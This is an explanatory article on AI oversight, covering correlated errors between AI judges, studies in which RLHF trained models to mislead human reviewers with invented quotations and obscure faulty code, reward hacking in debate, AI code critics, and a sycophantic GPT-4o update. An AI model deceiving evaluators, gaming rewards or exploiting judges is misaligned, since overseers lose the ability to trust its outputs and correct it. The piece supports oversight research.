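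The last column doesn't change, because oracle choice would fix 30% of the AI's errors at any accuracy. If the AI is 98% accurate, oracle choice would leave 14 errors instead of 20, which could matter a great deal if each error is a missed act of sabotage.

The hurdle is also easier to clear when missed errors do more harm than false alarms. Suppose all 20 errors are unsafe plans that the AI approved, and the overseer can only veto plans. Accepting every veto would stop 6 unsafe plans and block at most 98 safe ones. That reduces total harm if carrying out an unsafe plan is more than about 16 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

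Proving that a rule works also becomes harder. A very good rule might make 5 of the 6 possible corrections and accept only 2 of the 98 mistaken corrections, a net gain of 3 per 1,000 cases. A developer would need about 7,000 labelled cases for that gain to reach three standard errors. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, about a third of the AI's apparent errors would be labelling errors.

The overseer's 30% correction rate may also fall as the AI improves, because the easiest errors to spot may disappear first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four games, including a search for hidden flaws in code. Every oversight method succeeded less often as the AI being overseen grew stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI consultant argued for a single answer. Judges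 agreed more often with stronger consultants, which reduced the judges' accuracy.

### AI judges that share the AI's mistakes

A developer who finds people too inaccurate may use a second AI to check the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when the two models make similar mistakes. Their measure compares how often two models give the same answer with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

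similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models might each be right on 800 of 1,000 four-option questions and both be wrong on 100. Independent models of that accuracy would give the same answer about 65.3% of the time. If the two models always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, they agree on 800 questions and their similarity is 0.42, compared with 700 questions and a similarity of 0.13 if they always choose different wrong options. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

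Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight judges, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models also tend to resemble good judges. But after they accounted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

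Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B). This can happen without the judge recognising its relative, because it will mark a wrong answer right if it would give the same wrong answer itself.

#### What a weaker supervisor can add

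Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained small models on the correct answers for a task, then used those models to label training data for larger ones. The averages cover 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Small supervisor | 79.2% |
| Larger model trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
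| Larger model trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
| Oracle choice between the supervisor and the model in the row above | 89.2% |

The 2.9-point difference between the last two rows is the improvement the supervisor could still add, because even after training on correct answers, the larger model failed on some cases that the small one got right. The larger models also learned more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 once the team accounted for the gap in accuracy.

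On the cases that only the supervisor got right, the larger model trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time. It may have learned some of those answers from the supervisor, but others may have been luck. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would learn as much from people's different mistakes.

### How training for approval changes the errors

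Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model called the *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards the first model for giving answers that win approval, whether or not they are right.

Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers. A human overseer catches 70% of them and an AI judge catches 80%, independently. The developer then trains the model to produce answers that both approve. Training might remove three-quarters of the errors that at least one of them catches. In a worse outcome, a third of those removed errors come back in a form that neither catches.

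| | Before training | Caught errors removed | Some errors disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges catch | 112 | 28 | 28 |
| Only overseer catches | 28 | 7 | 7 |
| Only AI judge catches | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Neither catches | 12 | 12 | 59 |
| Total errors | 200 | 59 | 106 |
| Share that neither catches | 6% | 20% | 56% |
| Correlation between the judges' misses | 0 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The middle column shows an improvement, with 70% fewer total errors and no more of them getting past the judges than before. But the two judges now miss many of the same errors, even though neither judge has changed, because training has removed the errors they were good at catching. A developer who still assumed that 6% of errors go undetected would expect about 4 undetected errors in the new output, but there are 12.

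In the last column, almost five times as many errors get past both judges as before training. The developer might not notice, because total errors and the errors the judges report have both fallen.

### Does human feedback teach models to mislead?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A model based on Llama-2-7B answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, while one based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes to check each program, and could consult the story or run the code.

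The team trained the story model with two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. Programs earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
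| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With general preferences it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they can't have fallen because easily caught errors disappeared. The fall in catch rates therefore resembles the last column of the invented table.

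After training, the story model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and fewer contradictions. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test that reviewers wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

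The training did not use the reviewers' verdicts on these answers. But the reward for programs resembled the reviewers' methods, because the team chose it after seeing that reviewers usually wrote two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). So an overseer whom developers keep out of training may still miss the errors that training leaves behind, if the overseer checks answers the same way the reward does.

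#### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that faults in the training set-up may account for much of this result. The software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the story model could not learn to answer correctly. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could not assess whether its answers were correct.

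Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using the newer Llama 3.1 and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that reward was increasing at the expense of correctness. They then shortened the stories again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur, so that pattern depended on more than the missing text.

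They did not repeat the human study, the other story experiment or the programming experiment, where the software had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Even so, their results greatly weaken the evidence that ordinary RLHF has such a large effect. The original experiment is still relevant to the narrower case where the reward comes from a judge who cannot check the answer. Overseers could be in that position with an AI that knows much more than they do.

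Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some further evidence. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers. On one set of tasks, the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

### AI critics

An AI can point out possible errors for a person to check instead of giving a verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code with or without CriticGPT's comments, and each review took about 50 minutes. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own.

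| Reviewer | Missed problems | Invented problems |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Most | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Fewer | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About as few as CriticGPT | In between |

The team of people and CriticGPT did not beat the better single judge at either finding real problems or avoiding invented ones, but it balanced the two better. CriticGPT could invent fewer problems by making fewer comments, but it then missed more real ones. On naturally occurring bugs, the team did better than CriticGPT did at any setting. People contributed mainly by deleting bad comments and seldom added new ones.

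A person had already caught each of these natural bugs, so the test left out the kind that people usually miss. CriticGPT caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than people did, even though the contractors who inserted them had tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating that far for only 6% of the answers rated flawless.

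The comparison is imperfect because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out. Some reviewers may also have believed reports of problems that did not exist. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about problems CriticGPT had invented. If a critic repeatedly leads people to the same mistakes, training on their labels could pass those mistakes on to the next model.

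#### Code review since CriticGPT

OpenAI now uses AI reviewers in everyday programming. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe one based on GPT-5-Codex and its successor, which can search a whole project and run its code. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. The team judges a comment by its expected value:

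P(right) × harm avoided − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

They accepted missing more bugs so that the comments would usually be worth reading, since programmers switch off a reviewer whose comments often aren't useful. This makes a review with no comments weaker evidence that the code is safe, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start treating it as a guarantee.

The same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so shared blind spots are a particular concern. Authors changed their code after 46% of comments on code written entirely by the AI, compared with 53% on human-written code. The reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in AI-written code, especially when it had little computing time. Trębacz and colleagues still consider it similarly effective on both kinds of code. But an earlier AI reviewer had reported the known bugs and people had confirmed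 them, so the test didn't measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that both had missed.

A shared critique may also make people's judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a feasibility study in which four people assessed research with the same AI critique and gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI then rated its own critique 8 and found nothing wrong with it. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement.

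### Debate under pressure

In a debate, an AI that hides an error faces an opponent with a reason to expose it. This should make training for approval less dangerous if exposing an error is easier than hiding it. The first results are mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training produced less *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task well) than ordinary AI feedback. In another, by Wells and colleagues, debate training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

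The human judges in Carro and colleagues' own experiments scored far below GPT-5.2, but the comparison was harsh on people. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. When they instructed GPT-5.2 to hold true or false beliefs in similar proportions, it was right only 52.5% of the time after the debate, compared with 57.6% for people. (A model told to hold a belief may just be playing a part, so this comparison isn't fair either.)

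People's confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Across two of the experiments, judges were right in 61.3% of all judgments, but in 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence, which were 28% of the total. Discussing the debate with others afterwards did not make judges more accurate.

Discussion among AI judges could do harm when they were all copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models with different personas, minority judges did better on both measures, giving up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

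### Is human review still worth the cost?

McAleese and colleagues argue that typical people can no longer evaluate AI output consistently without help, and that AI critics will keep improving while human intelligence will not. Human review also takes a lot of time. At ten minutes per case, an overseer would need about 167 hours to judge the 1,000 cases in the example with the 98% accurate AI. That is 28 hours for each of the 6 possible corrections, not counting the time needed to separate them from the 98 mistaken objections. If the AI judge were right 85% of the time, each possible correction would take under 4 hours.

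The main argument for keeping human overseers is still that their blind spots may differ from those AI systems share. That argument is stronger if models' mistakes become more alike as models grow more capable, as Goel and colleagues found.

People are also needed when the right answer depends on what someone wants. Trębacz and colleagues note that many apparent bugs are misunderstandings of what the programmer intended. A more capable reviewer may guess the intention better, but the programmer still decides whether the guess was right.

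Quick approval is a poor guide to what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o extremely eager to please. The model encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

People make some of their mistakes as reviewers because they lack time. In Wen and colleagues' story task, the reviewers who accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers had three minutes per answer. The answer key also came from people, three to five per question, but they had read the stories without a time limit.
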